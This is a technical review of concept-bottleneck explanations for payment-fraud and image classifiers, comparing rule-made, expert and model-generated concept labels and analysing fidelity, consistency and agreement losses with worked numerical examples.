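They then tested the chosen model on payments made two months after those they had used to select it. Its mean AUC over twelve concepts was 0.8446, but the labels in this test also came from the rules.

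### The same model against the analysts

Three of the company's fraud experts reviewed 1,561 payments and marked the concepts they noticed. Balayan and colleagues kept 561 of these payments as a test set. The unchanged model had a mean AUC of 0.5393 on that set, compared with 0.5 for random scores.

They next trained the model further on the other 1,000 expert-labelled payments, a stage they call human teaching. The mean rose to 0.6125.

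| Concept | Rule-made labels | Expert labels, before teaching | Expert labels, after teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.850 | 0.291 | 0.712 |
| Suspicious IP | 0.919 | 0.476 | 0.722 |
| Suspicious billing shipping | 0.892 | 0.594 | 0.753 |
| Suspicious delivery | 0.647 | 0.596 | 0.637 |
| Suspicious email | 0.938 | 0.623 | 0.722 |
| Suspicious payment | 0.916 | 0.697 | 0.717 |
| Suspicious device | 0.886 | 0.735 | 0.780 |
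| High speed ordering | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.687 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.940 | 0.462 | 0.364 |
| All details match | 0.647 | 0.350 | 0.398 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.717 | 0.415 | 0.343 |
| Good customer history | 0.837 | 0.425 | 0.327 |

(The last two columns actually average 0.533 and 0.597, slightly below the printed means. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.)

Over half of the net improvement comes from "suspicious items" alone. Four concepts got worse: "high speed ordering", "suspicious customer", "nothing suspicious" and "good customer history". The last three, along with "all details match", ended below 0.5, which is worse than guessing at random. "Suspicious customer" ended at 0.364, which means that, given one payment with the concept and one without, the model scores the wrong one higher about 64% of the time, so an analyst deciding where to look would do better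 to ignore that score.

JOEL probably learned the rules rather than the analysts' judgement. For "suspicious items", it predicted the rule-based labels well but ranked payments nearly backwards when compared with the experts' labels, so the experts evidently did not have the risky list's product styles in mind. "Suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment" share at least one rule, and the model did almost equally well on both when the labels came from rules. Against the experts' labels, its final scores were 0.364 for one and 0.717 for the other.

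If a network only imitates the rules, it isn't clear why a merchant would use it for explanations. The rules have already run by the time the analyst sees the payment, and a rule's finding that "this user tried six cards last week" is easier to check than the concept label "suspicious customer". The network would have to add something, such as recognising a suspicious customer when no rule fires, and the experts' labels provide little evidence that it does.

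We should be careful about the size of the drop. The figures of 0.8446 and 0.5393 come from different payments, so the labels aren't the only thing that changed. A test set of 561 payments may also contain few examples of a rare concept, which would make its AUC unreliable. The experts' own accuracy ranged from only 0.597 to 0.636 in a small preliminary test, where the minimum for taking part was 0.5. Balayan and colleagues suspect that the experts understood some concepts differently, and they propose keeping only feedback on which several experts agree. They don't report how often the three experts agreed, so we can't tell how high an AUC any model could have reached on these labels.

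### Mixing weak and expert labels

Belém and colleagues, who had all worked on JOEL, then looked for a better way to combine the two kinds of label. They had about six million payments and 14 concepts. Experts had labelled about 1,300 payments, of which 842 were available for training. About 4.8 million others had weak concept labels from the rules. All the payments had reliable decision labels.

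Their baseline trained on the 842 expert-labelled payments and nothing else. They compared it with two strategies:

- **Two-stage training.** The network first trains on the 4.8 million weakly labelled payments. The developer then freezes its hidden layers and adjusts only the concept and decision layers on expert labels, or on batches that mix expert and weak labels.
- **Hybrid training.** The network trains from scratch on mixed batches, in which 10% of the payments have expert labels.

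Freezing the hidden layers is a precaution, since Belém and colleagues warn that large updates on a small dataset can make a network forget how to detect fraud. In JOEL's teaching stage, the learning rate had gone up from 0.0001 to 0.05, which may partly explain the damage to some concepts.

They scored decisions by fraud recall at a 5% false positive rate, and concepts by mean average precision, which is high when a model ranks the concepts that are present above those that are absent. They tested every model on expert-labelled payments.

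| Training | Fraud recall | Concept precision |
|---|---|---|
| 842 expert-labelled payments | About 15% for the best model | Above 50% for six models |
| Weak labels only (first stage) | Mostly above 50% | 20% to 30% |
| Weak labels, then mixed batches | 45% to 80% | 28% to 40%, or 45% to 60% with more expert labels |
| Hybrid from scratch | Mostly above 54% | Better than weak labels only, worse than the fine-tuned models |

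Two-stage training with only expert labels in the second stage gave the best compromise. It improved performance on decisions by 417.8% and on concepts by 9.26% over the baseline.

The first of these figures, a 417.8% gain in recall, is so large because the baseline had very little training data. The baseline's recall was about 15% and the network's was about 78%, which is a good result, but the network was trained on 4.8 million payments with true decision labels and the baseline on 842. Nobody would train a fraud classifier on 842 payments when millions of labelled ones are available. Belém and colleagues say the gain is unsurprising given this difference in training data.

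A fairer baseline would have used all the decision labels and applied the concept loss only to the 842 payments with expert labels. Comparing it with the two-stage model would show how much the weak concept labels contribute. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the first stage helped mainly because the network learned useful hidden layers from millions of decision labels, which it might have learned just as well without the rules.

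The concept column is more informative. The network trained on 4.8 million weak labels predicted the experts' concepts worse than the better baselines did, although it had about 5,700 times as many payments to learn from. Belém and colleagues blame noise in the labels, citing the low Jaccard similarity between the rule-made and expert labels (the number of concepts that both sources assign to a payment, divided by the number that at least one assigns). In the mixed batches, concept accuracy rose with the share of expert labels. A fraud team with a limited budget would therefore probably gain more from having its analysts label a few hundred payments than from writing more rules.

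### Why the kind of error matters

Label errors do less harm when they are random. Suppose a concept is truly present with probability q for payments with certain features, and each label has a probability p of being flipped. The average label for these payments is then

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = p + (1 − 2p)q

Training with cross-entropy moves the predicted probability towards this average. With p = 0.4, the average is 0.4 + 0.2q, so all the scores end up between 0.4 and 0.6. They are badly calibrated, but as long as p is under 0.5, a payment with a higher q still gets a higher score. Given enough data, this preserves the ranking and therefore the AUC, but the differences between payments become harder to learn when data is limited.

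*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) tested this kind of error by randomly flipping concept labels in training. Models trained with ordinary cross-entropy lost significant decision and concept accuracy on all but one dataset. Accuracy fell less with a loss based on preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Even with 40% of the labels flipped, simple bottleneck models trained with this loss could outperform more complex models trained with cross-entropy.

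Errors in labels made by rules are systematic rather than random. If a loyal customer buys a "risky" style of trainers every month, the rule fires and the label is wrong each time. The network then learns how likely the rule is to fire, which may be positively correlated, negatively correlated or uncorrelated with the concept. Training on more payments of the same kind only makes it better at predicting when the rule fires. This would explain how JOEL could reach 0.850 for "suspicious items" on one set of labels and 0.291 on another, a gap that random flips alone could not produce. A loss designed to tolerate random errors may therefore help little with labels made by rules, and the experiment with flipped labels doesn't test whether it does.

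### Language and vision models as labellers

With images, developers can now get concept labels from a general-purpose model. Label-free concept bottlenecks, which need no labels from people, use CLIP, a model that turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a phrase that fits it get similar embeddings. To label a bird photograph for "red breast", a program computes the cosine similarity between the photograph's embedding and the phrase's. The concept network then learns to reproduce these scores for every image and concept. A related design, LaBo, skips that step and passes CLIP's scores straight to the decision layer.

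VLG-CBM labels concepts with Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions. The detector returns a box and a confidence score for each concept it finds, and the developer discards low-confidence detections. The remaining detections provide yes-or-no labels for the concept loss. Training on cut-outs of the boxed regions also discourages the network from recognising a concept by its background.

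A language model often proposes the list of concepts as well. Debole, Passerini and colleagues note in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) that some of the proposed concepts are irrelevant or not visible in a picture, yet can still affect the decision. When they tested the labelling separately by giving the models lists of concepts written by people, the labels still differed considerably from those of human annotators on some tasks. They also found that good decisions did not guarantee good concepts. In their example, a model mistakenly detects a necktie on a celebrity and correctly classifies him as a man.

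More recently, in *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) trained bottlenecks on four image datasets and compared the predicted concepts with human labels. The table gives the mean AUC.

| Labels used in training | Simple 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | Skin lesions | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels on every image | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Expert labels on 340 images | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
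| CLIP scores used directly (LaBo) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| CLIP scores (label-free bottleneck) | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 340 expert-labelled images plus CLIP embeddings | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

These figures describe the concepts after training, so some of the error could come from how a network learned from the labels rather than from the labels themselves. LaBo is the exception because it has no concept network, so its row shows how well CLIP labels concepts.

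On three of the four datasets, an ordinary bottleneck with expert labels on 340 images had more accurate concepts than any model that relied on machine-made labels. The exception was birds, where Grounding DINO did well, though it did no better than chance on skin lesions. The results for birds also confirm the point about neckties. The label-free bottleneck's concepts were slightly worse than random, yet it identified species almost as well as the fully expert-labelled one, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.67 compared with 0.69. Anyone who judged the label-free model only by its decisions would wrongly assume that its concepts were accurate.

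The last row of the table is Debole and colleagues' own method, VH-CBM. It uses CLIP only for the embeddings and leaves the labelling to people. For each concept, a statistical model called a Gaussian process spreads the expert labels to other images. The similarity between two images falls with the distance d between their embeddings, in proportion to

exp(−d² / 2ρ²)

where ρ sets how far a label reaches. An image close to several that the experts marked "red breast" gets a high score, and one far from any labelled image gets an uncertain score. The developer then trains the decision layer on these scores for the whole dataset. Because the model keeps track of its uncertainty, it can also pick the concepts for which another expert label would help most. The picked labels aren't essential to the result, as a version that chose at random still outperformed the alternatives.

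VH-CBM's concept scores are also better calibrated. Its calibration error was 0.02 to 0.04 on all four datasets, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the bottleneck with expert labels on every image. This matters to an analyst who reads a score of 0.8 as a four-in-five chance that the concept is present.

Like the fraud results, these results suggest that a small number of expert labels helps most, with a large model or a large dataset used to extend them to more examples. But 340 images can be anywhere from 0.71% of a dataset, for the shapes, to 7%, for the birds.

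*Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a labelling procedure that avoids two of the faults in the fraud rules. It labels only some of the images for each concept and uses three label values, so that an unlabelled image isn't treated as lacking the concept. It also takes positive and negative examples from across the classes. Nearly all the fraud rules, by contrast, flag suspicious behaviour, so a network can easily learn several "suspicious" concepts that all mean "probably fraud".

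Developers have also built concept bottlenecks from language models. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one, the Text Bottleneck Model, in which a language model both finds the concepts and measures them in each document. Sun and colleagues object that the step from document to concept is then a black box. The objection is fair if the goal is to understand the whole computation, but it matters less to an analyst, who can check the label "suspicious email" against the address on her screen without knowing how the model produced it.

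A language model could presumably label payments in the same way, by reading the case file and answering a question about each concept, but none of these experiments tested this. It might do poorly, since the vision models did worst on skin lesions, the dataset that calls for the most specialised knowledge, and fraud analysis is also specialised. A team using such labels would still need its analysts to label a few hundred payments, if only to find out how often the model was wrong.

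### Learning concepts without labels

A network can also find its own concepts, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining networks did in 2018. The two researchers wanted concepts that preserve the relevant information, don't overlap, and can be understood by people. The first two requirements are easy to turn into a loss, but it's hard to write a formula for whether a person would understand a concept.

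In *Rationalization through Concepts*, Antognini and Faltings (2021) made every concept a piece of text. Their model, ConRAT, picks several short, fixed-length passages from a review and decides which are relevant. It then adds up their contributions to predict whether the review is positive. Besides the classification loss, the model is trained with one penalty for overlapping passages and another for concepts with similar internal representations. Both penalties are explanation losses, but neither compares a concept with a label.

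The researchers trained ConRAT on 50,000 beer reviews using only the overall rating. Readers had separately marked which sentences in 994 reviews dealt with appearance, aroma, palate, taste or the overall impression. The 20-word passages ConRAT chose matched these marks with an average F1 of 44.9%. The best alternative, which trained a separate model on each aspect's ratings, scored 34.8%. ConRAT also did best when crowdworkers saw a single passage and had to guess both its aspect and whether the opinion was favourable.

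The concepts did not come with names, however. Antognini and Faltings trained ten, kept the five that overlapped least, and matched each by hand with the closest aspect. They warn that nothing stops the model from using spurious correlations. When they removed the penalty for overlap from a version with five concepts and shorter passages, accuracy rose from 89.64% to 91.05%, but the match with readers' marks fell from 26.90% to 18.37%. They attribute the extra accuracy to spurious correlations.

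Sun and colleagues went further with a system called ECO-Concept, which uses a language model to judge during training whether a concept makes sense. It has 20 concept slots. For each word in a text, the slots compete for attention, so that most words belong to only a few concepts. Adding up a slot's attention over the text gives the strength of that concept, and the classifier bases its decision on these 20 numbers alone. The first phase of training adds two penalties to the classification loss, one to keep each concept consistent between texts and one to keep the concepts distinct. (As printed, the formula for the second penalty and its weight both have a minus sign, which would pull the concepts together. One of them is probably a misprint, because removing the penalty made the concepts less distinct or left them no more so.)

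The second phase adds the comprehensibility loss:

1. For each concept, GPT-4o reads the ten texts in which it is strongest, with the slot's attention marked, and writes a summary of what the concept means.
2. If GPT-4o finds a meaning, GPT-4o-mini gets the summary and up to 100 other texts, and highlights the words that fit.
3. The loss is the squared difference between this highlighting and the slot's own attention. Concepts that matter more to the decision count for more.
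4. If GPT-4o finds no meaning, the target is zero attention everywhere, so training weakens the concept.

The idea is that a summary is accurate and its concept makes sense if a reader who knows only the summary can predict which words the slot attends to. The system repeats the cycle until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds. It needs no language model after training.

Across seven text datasets, ECO-Concept classified about as accurately as an ordinary network of the same kind. The added loss made little difference to accuracy and improved the concepts on most tasks. Even so, an automatic check found no clear meaning in three to eight of the 20 concepts in each model.

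Sun and colleagues also ran a human study on a crowdsourcing site. In the first test, 42 participants saw four highlighted texts and had to find the one that didn't share a concept with the others, which they would get right 25% of the time by guessing. They succeeded 70% to 90% of the time with ECO-Concept's concepts, depending on the dataset, and less often with those of the three alternatives.

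In the second test, 24 participants tried to predict the model's output for beer reviews and news articles. When they saw ECO-Concept's explanations, their accuracy rose from 80.8% to 98.3% on beer and from 70.8% to 86.7% on news. These gains are weak evidence that participants understood the concepts, because the explanations also showed how much each concept contributed to each class, and a participant could work out much of the answer from those contributions alone. Cockatiel, a post-hoc method, did nearly as well, with 96.7% on beer and 83.3% on news. The test used 20 texts per dataset and three participants for each question, so the two methods differed by one answer in 60 on beer.

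The odd-one-out test is better evidence that people can recognise the concepts. But the participants were crowdworkers reading reviews and news, and recognising a common theme in four texts is easier than deciding whether a concept is true of a particular case. To check "suspicious email", an analyst needs to know what counts as suspicious, which she and her colleagues can agree on in advance. A discovered concept has only a summary that a language model wrote from ten examples. If the summary is "unusual urgency" and the analyst sees nothing urgent in the order, she can't tell whether the classifier made a mistake or the summary describes the concept badly, which is the same ambiguity that post-hoc explanations have.

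Such a concept also has no expert labels, so nobody can measure its concept accuracy. The network keeps a concept because it helps with the decision, so the network's list may leave out things analysts routinely check. A fraud team could still use the method to look for patterns missing from its own list. The team would then have to show these patterns to the analysts, agree on definitions for the ones they recognise, and have some payments labelled by hand.

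## What does it mean for an explanation to be consistent with the model's output?

Suppose a classifier rejects a payment, and the analyst sees the concept "suspicious email" next to the decision. This explanation could be consistent with the decision in at least four ways. The classifier may have computed the decision from the concepts alone. A separate calculation from the concepts may lead to the same decision. Changing a concept may change the decision in the direction the analyst expects. Or the concepts and the decision may satisfy rules that the fraud team wrote.

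A model can pass any one of these tests and fail another. The examples below reuse the decision layer from the worked payment example, which gives "suspicious email" a weight of 2, "suspicious payment" 1.5 and "good customer history" −2, with a bias of −1. The classifier rejects the payment if the score is above zero.

### Four tests of consistency

**By construction.** Write c(x) for the concept scores of payment x and ŷ(x) for the classifier's decision. An explanation is consistent by construction if

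ŷ(x) = f(c(x))

for some function f, as in a concept bottleneck. A developer can check this by reading the code. It follows that two payments with the same concept scores always get the same decision.

This holds for the scores, but not necessarily for what the analyst sees. Suppose her screen lists every concept that scores above 0.5. The payment in the worked example scores 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 on the three concepts, which gives 0.6, so the classifier rejects it. Another payment scores 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, which gives −0.25, so the classifier approves it. The screen shows only "suspicious email" for both payments.

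**Agreement.** A second function, r, turns the concepts into a decision of its own, and the test is whether it matches the classifier's. Fidelity is the share of N cases in which it does:

fidelity = (1/N) · Σᵢ 1[ r(c(xᵢ)) = ŷ(xᵢ) ]

The bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Sarkar and colleagues say that this measure does not apply to bottlenecks, because their output comes from the concepts, which makes the match automatic. The measure becomes informative if r receives only the list on the screen. For the payment that the bottleneck approved, "suspicious email" alone gives 2 − 1 = 1, which implies a rejection.

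**Under intervention.** Set concept j to 1 and then to 0, leave the other concepts alone, and compare the classifier's scores:

Δⱼ = score(cⱼ = 1) − score(cⱼ = 0)

If the explanation lists "suspicious email" as a reason to reject, Δⱼ should be positive. A stricter test requires the decision itself to change. In a bottleneck with a single decision layer, Δⱼ is the weight wⱼ, so the score always changes, but not always in the right direction, because two overlapping concepts can easily get weights of opposite sign.

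It also matters which output changes when the concepts are altered. Sarkar and colleagues set every strongly active concept to zero and predicted the class again from the remaining concepts. On animal photographs, the accuracy of this prediction fell from 83.30% to 35.92%. The drop shows that their concept branch uses the concepts, but it isn't evidence about the classifier, which makes its own prediction without them, so that prediction would not have changed.

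**Logical.** The fraud team writes a set of rules, and the test is whether the concepts and the decision together satisfy all of them. Two rules might be:

- "Nothing suspicious" never appears with a "suspicious" concept.
- The classifier never rejects a payment that has "nothing suspicious".

A developer can test for consistency by counting the payments that break a rule. This is the least demanding test of the model, because a program could pass it by deleting "nothing suspicious" from the screen whenever those words conflicted with the model's output.

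The following invented cases show how the tests come apart.

| Case | By construction | Agreement | Under intervention | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bottleneck with sensible weights predicts both "suspicious email" and "nothing suspicious", and rejects | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A classifier rejects because of the delivery country, while a separate branch predicts "suspicious email" and also arrives at a rejection | No | Yes | No | Yes |
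| A classifier uses "suspicious payment", "good customer history" and a direct signal from the delivery country, and rejects | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A parallel model predicts "suspicious email" and approves | No | No | No | Yes |

In the case with the direct signal, the two concepts alone give 1.5 − 2 − 1 = −1.5, which implies an approval. The delivery country adds 2.5 and brings the score to 1, so the classifier rejects. If the analyst switches off "suspicious payment", the score falls to −0.5 and the classifier approves. The intervention works as she would expect, even though the concepts alone imply the opposite of the original decision.

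### Consistent concepts can be false

None of the four tests uses the case file. Suppose a developer accidentally swaps the names of two outputs after training, so that "suspicious email" appears when the network has detected a suspicious device, and vice versa. The decision still depends only on the concepts, the separate calculation still agrees, both concepts still raise the score, and the two rules treat both concepts alike. All four results stay the same, but the analyst now checks the email address when the problem is the device.

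Sarkar and colleagues provide some evidence that an explanation can agree more with the model's output even though its concepts are less accurate. On bird photographs, their model had higher fidelity when trained without concept labels than with them (97.52% against 95.87%), but its concepts were further from the true ones (an average distance of 1.29 against 1.14). The distances are only a rough guide, because concepts learned without labels have no names to match with the true ones.

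Logical rules can expose some false concepts. If an explanation lists both "nothing suspicious" and "suspicious email", at least one of them must be wrong, provided the rule that they exclude each other is right. A fraud team could use such rules to find errors without opening any case files. Passing this test proves little, though, because an explanation can obey every rule and still be false.

True concepts don't guarantee consistency either, because the classifier may not use them. It can approve a payment whose email is suspicious, and changing the concepts has no effect on its decision. Rules between concepts would still hold because the concepts are true, but rules linking concepts to the decision could fail, since the classifier might reject a payment that has nothing suspicious about it.

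### What an average fidelity leaves out

Suppose a fraud team tests its explanations on 10,000 payments and finds 97% fidelity. This means the concepts imply a different decision from the classifier's on 300 payments. The team sends 1,000 of the payments to analysts, and these include 240 of the 300 disagreements.

| Payments | Number | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided automatically | 9,000 | 60 | 99.3% |
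| Sent for review | 1,000 | 240 | 76.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 97.0% |

The analysts see a mismatch in 24% of their cases. The 97% average is correct, but most of the payments it covers have explanations that nobody reads.

These numbers are invented, but disagreements probably are more common in the review queue, because it contains the payments with scores near the cut-off. If the classifier gives a fraud probability of 0.53 and the concepts give 0.48, the two fall on opposite sides of the 0.5 cut-off. The same gap between 0.95 and 0.90 would not change the decision.

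A team that knows only its average fidelity can still calculate the maximum mismatch rate among reviewed payments. If the explanation and the model's output disagree on a share e of all payments, and a share q go to review, the maximum is e/q. With 3% disagreement and 10% sent for review, that is 30%. The online merchant that Amarasinghe and colleagues describe sends 14.7% of its payments to analysts, so 3% disagreement would allow a mismatch in up to about 20% of reviews.

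Rare classes make the average even less informative. If the classifier rejects 3% of payments, a useless explanation that always implies "approve" has a fidelity of 97%. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, recommends comparing scores with naive or random baselines, since few measures have an agreed threshold for a good result. For fraud, the obvious baseline is an explanation that always implies "approve".

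The fraud team should therefore measure fidelity on the review queue itself. This requires no new labels, because the software already has both decisions. The software could also warn the analyst about each mismatch when the payment reaches her.

### Concepts that guarantee the decision

Changing one concept at a time can mislead when several concepts support the same decision. For example, a payment with "suspicious email" and "suspicious payment" but no good history scores 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5. Switching off the email concept leaves 0.5, and switching off the payment concept leaves 1, so the classifier rejects either way. An analyst who tried each change separately might conclude that neither concept mattered. But switching off both gives −1, and the classifier approves.

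A stricter approach looks for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a set that guarantees the decision regardless of the other concepts, and it is minimal, meaning that dropping any concept from it loses the guarantee. This payment has two such explanations, "suspicious email" alone and "suspicious payment" alone. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal changes the decision. For this payment, that set contains both concepts.

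"Smallest" here means only that every member is necessary to the set. A case can have several such sets, and they can differ in size.

Researchers had worked with these definitions for input features such as pixels. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, applied them to concepts. Let z be the model's internal representation of an image and k its original prediction. Let b be a list with a 1 for each concept to keep and a 0 for each concept to erase. A set X is sufficient if

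head(erase(z, b)) = k for every b that keeps all the concepts in X

where "head" is the last part of the network, which turns the representation into a class. X is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and no smaller set inside it is.

They use CLIP to find a direction for each concept because their models have no concept outputs. They average CLIP's embeddings of several captions that mention the concept, and fit a linear map between CLIP's representations and those of the vision model. A concept's strength is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the image's representation. To erase a concept, they change the representation until the concept's strength is zero. They try three ways of doing this, and acknowledge that erasing one concept may also change the strength of others.

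Checking every combination becomes impossible as the number of concepts grows. If X contains 10 of 300 concepts, there are 2²⁹⁰ combinations of the rest. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original. It is then enough to check the prediction once, with every concept outside X erased.

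The assumption can fail when some concepts count against the decision. If we add "good customer history" to the example payment, the score becomes 0.5, which is still a rejection.

| Concepts kept | Score with the rest erased | Lowest score for any combination of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious email | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Suspicious payment | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Both | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The quick check accepts "suspicious email" alone, because the score is 1 when every other concept is erased. But if the good history is restored while "suspicious payment" stays erased, the score is −1 and the classifier approves. Only the two suspicious concepts together guarantee the rejection. The quick check is therefore poorly suited to a fraud list with both suspicious and reassuring concepts.

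Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption on vision models by restoring up to ten randomly chosen concepts, one at a time, to sets that had passed the quick check. On average, the prediction stayed the same in 52.52% to 99.12% of the checks, depending on the model and the kind of image. They argue that this supports the method probabilistically, and they chose to test the combinations where failures were most likely. Still, a single exception is enough to rule out a guarantee, and in the worst case the prediction changed in nearly half the checks.

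The contrastive explanations don't depend on the assumption. If erasing only part of a set changes the prediction, that part is a smaller contrastive set, and the search would have chosen it instead. The contrastive sets are therefore the more dependable result, though they still rely on the erasure working properly.

Another difficulty is the number of explanations. Canizales and colleagues found anywhere from a few to thousands of sets of concepts per image, depending on the model and search method. Sets of one or two concepts tended to apply to the most images, and in most of the groups they studied, ten or fewer sets covered all the images. A developer examining a group of errors can manage that many, but an analyst looking at one payment would need some rule for choosing which set to see.

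Some of the sets also name things that aren't in the image. For satellite images that CLIP correctly classified as annual crops, "fairy" alone was sufficient, and so was "coal". Both were among the five most widely applicable explanations for that class, and both passed a stricter test than ordinary agreement. The model may be using a spurious pattern, or the direction labelled "fairy" may represent something else. Canizales and colleagues raise a similar doubt about another network, VGG19. Its less plausible explanations may reflect a poor map to CLIP rather than VGG19's own reasoning.

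### One word, several measurements

Much of the literature uses "consistency" to mean something unrelated to the model's output. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 papers that propose measures of explanation quality and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They use "consistency" for getting the same explanation when the evaluation is repeated, and "continuity" for getting similar explanations for similar inputs. They use "fidelity" for how well an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, a broader idea than the share of matching decisions.

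Eighteen of the 41 groups measure fidelity directly, and the review finds no accepted way to do it. The most common approach, used in 119 papers, compares explanations with known answers, often reasons marked by people. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that such comparisons tend to measure plausibility instead of fidelity. For example, if a classifier rejects a payment because of its delivery country, an explanation that correctly reports this will score badly if the analyst marked the email address as the reason.

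*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (Sakib, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency as the cosine similarity between the SHAP feature scores of two inputs with the same label, averaged over all such pairs. A high average is not always desirable. One fraudster may use a stolen card and another a false address, so good explanations of the two payments would differ even though both are labelled "fraudulent". The paper also computes this score on paraphrased inputs, but comparing each text directly with its own paraphrase would be a fairer test, since the meaning should stay the same.

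The meaning of "faithfulness" varies just as much. Sarkar and colleagues use it for how often a prediction made from the concepts matches the true class. If a classifier is right 60% of the time and its concept branch always agrees with it, fidelity is 100% but faithfulness is 60%, because the classifier's errors count against the explanation. Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) use the word differently in *ConceptSMILE*, a method for auditing concept-based explanations.

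| Source | Consistency | Fidelity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | Not measured | Share of cases where the concepts imply the classifier's decision | Accuracy of the decision implied by the concepts |
| Sakib and colleagues | Similarity of feature scores between inputs with the same label | Fall in confidence when the top five features are masked | Not measured |
| Mollapour and colleagues | Small variation between repeated runs | How well a simpler model predicts changes in concept scores | Correlation between masking a concept's evidence and the change in its score |

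A claim that an explanation method is "95% faithful" is therefore meaningless without the formula behind it.

### An audit that measures several of these at once

ConceptSMILE tests a concept explanation by altering the input. Mollapour and colleagues tried it on 40 photographs of the retina, with three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye). The concept scores came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and from Qwen2.5-VL, a general model that answers questions about pictures.

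The audit works as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into about seven regions.
2. Make 50 altered copies, each with a different combination of regions blacked out.
3. Get the concept scores for each copy and record how far they moved from the original.
4. Weight each copy by exp(−d²/σ²), where d is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Train a simpler model, made of decision trees, to predict the changes from the pattern of blacked-out regions.

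Fidelity is the R² of the simpler model, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average change. Faithfulness is the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence is masked and how far its score moves. Stability is the overlap between explanations before and after someone adds an irrelevant mark, such as a date, to the photograph. Consistency is the spread of the importance scores over repeated runs. (There is also a check of whether the important regions match clinically meaningful ones.)

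Average fidelity was 0.85 for MedSAM and 0.51 for Qwen, but the measures can disagree sharply on individual concepts. HRF and ODIR5K are two of the four sets of photographs.

| Concept scores | Fidelity (R²) | Faithfulness (correlation) | Stability with a date added | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, blood vessels, ODIR5K | 0.06 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.011 |
| Qwen, lesions, ODIR5K | 0.48 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.006 |
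| MedSAM, lesions, HRF | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.009 |
| MedSAM, optic disc, HRF | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.004 |

Qwen's lesion scores on ODIR5K had little relation to the effect of masking the lesions, with a correlation of 0.18 that was not statistically significant. Yet the scores barely varied between runs, and the date made no difference, so they would look excellent if we checked only stability and repeatability. Both are easy to achieve without using the evidence, since a model that always answered "no lesion" would be perfectly stable and repeatable.

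Qwen's scores for blood vessels show the opposite problem. They changed when the vessels were masked, but the simpler model could hardly predict by how much. This result is somewhat uncertain, because a different distance measure raises the reported R² to 0.51, although the weighted R² stays below 0.05.

The audit is only a demonstration because it uses ten photographs from each set. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that blacking out regions can create unrealistic images and that their measures don't prove causation. The experiment tests whether concept scores depend on the right part of the photograph. It involves no diagnosis, so it leaves open whether any decision depends on the concepts.

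A fraud team would need to test both links. It could blank out the email address and check whether "suspicious email" changes more than "suspicious device" does. It could then switch off "suspicious email" and see whether the classifier's own decision score falls.

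## How can a loss make a separate explanation agree with the classifier?

A concept bottleneck makes its decision from the concepts alone, so its concept list has to cover everything the decision depends on. It is hard for a few analysts to write such a complete list, so many developers prefer to give the classifier its own path from the features to the decision and predict the concepts in a side branch.

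There are also practical reasons to keep the explanation separate from the classifier. Bento and colleagues write that fraud detection models are often judged only on predictive performance, and that gradient boosting is still popular for data such as payment records. A gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so it has no hidden layer that a developer could turn into a concept layer. Their best gradient-boosted model also caught more fraud than a bottleneck. Sarkar and colleagues wanted a branch that developers could attach to standard image networks and train with or without concept labels.

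The side branch also makes a decision of its own from the concepts, and an agreement loss penalises any difference from the classifier's.

### Which side gives way

Let p be the classifier's fraud probability for a payment and r the probability that the branch computes from the concepts. A common agreement loss is cross-entropy with p in place of the true label:

agreement loss = −[ p · log(r) + (1 − p) · log(1 − r) ]

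Suppose an honest buyer has an odd email address. The classifier gives the payment a fraud probability of 0.3, correctly below 0.5, but the branch relies on "suspicious email" and gives 0.8. The agreement loss is 1.19. Lowering the branch's score or raising the classifier's would reduce this loss, and the training program does both if it can update both the branch and the classifier.

| Raw score | Slope from classification loss | Slope from agreement loss |
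|---|---|---|
| Branch | 0 | +0.50 |
| Classifier | +0.30 | −0.29 |

The slope of the agreement loss is r − p for the branch and −p(1 − p) · log(r / (1 − r)) for the classifier. The classifier's slope has the opposite sign from the slope of the classification loss. With equal weights, these two slopes almost cancel, so the classifier learns almost nothing from this payment. If the developer doubles the weight on agreement, the total slope becomes −0.28 and the classifier moves towards rejecting an honest buyer because the explanation was wrong.

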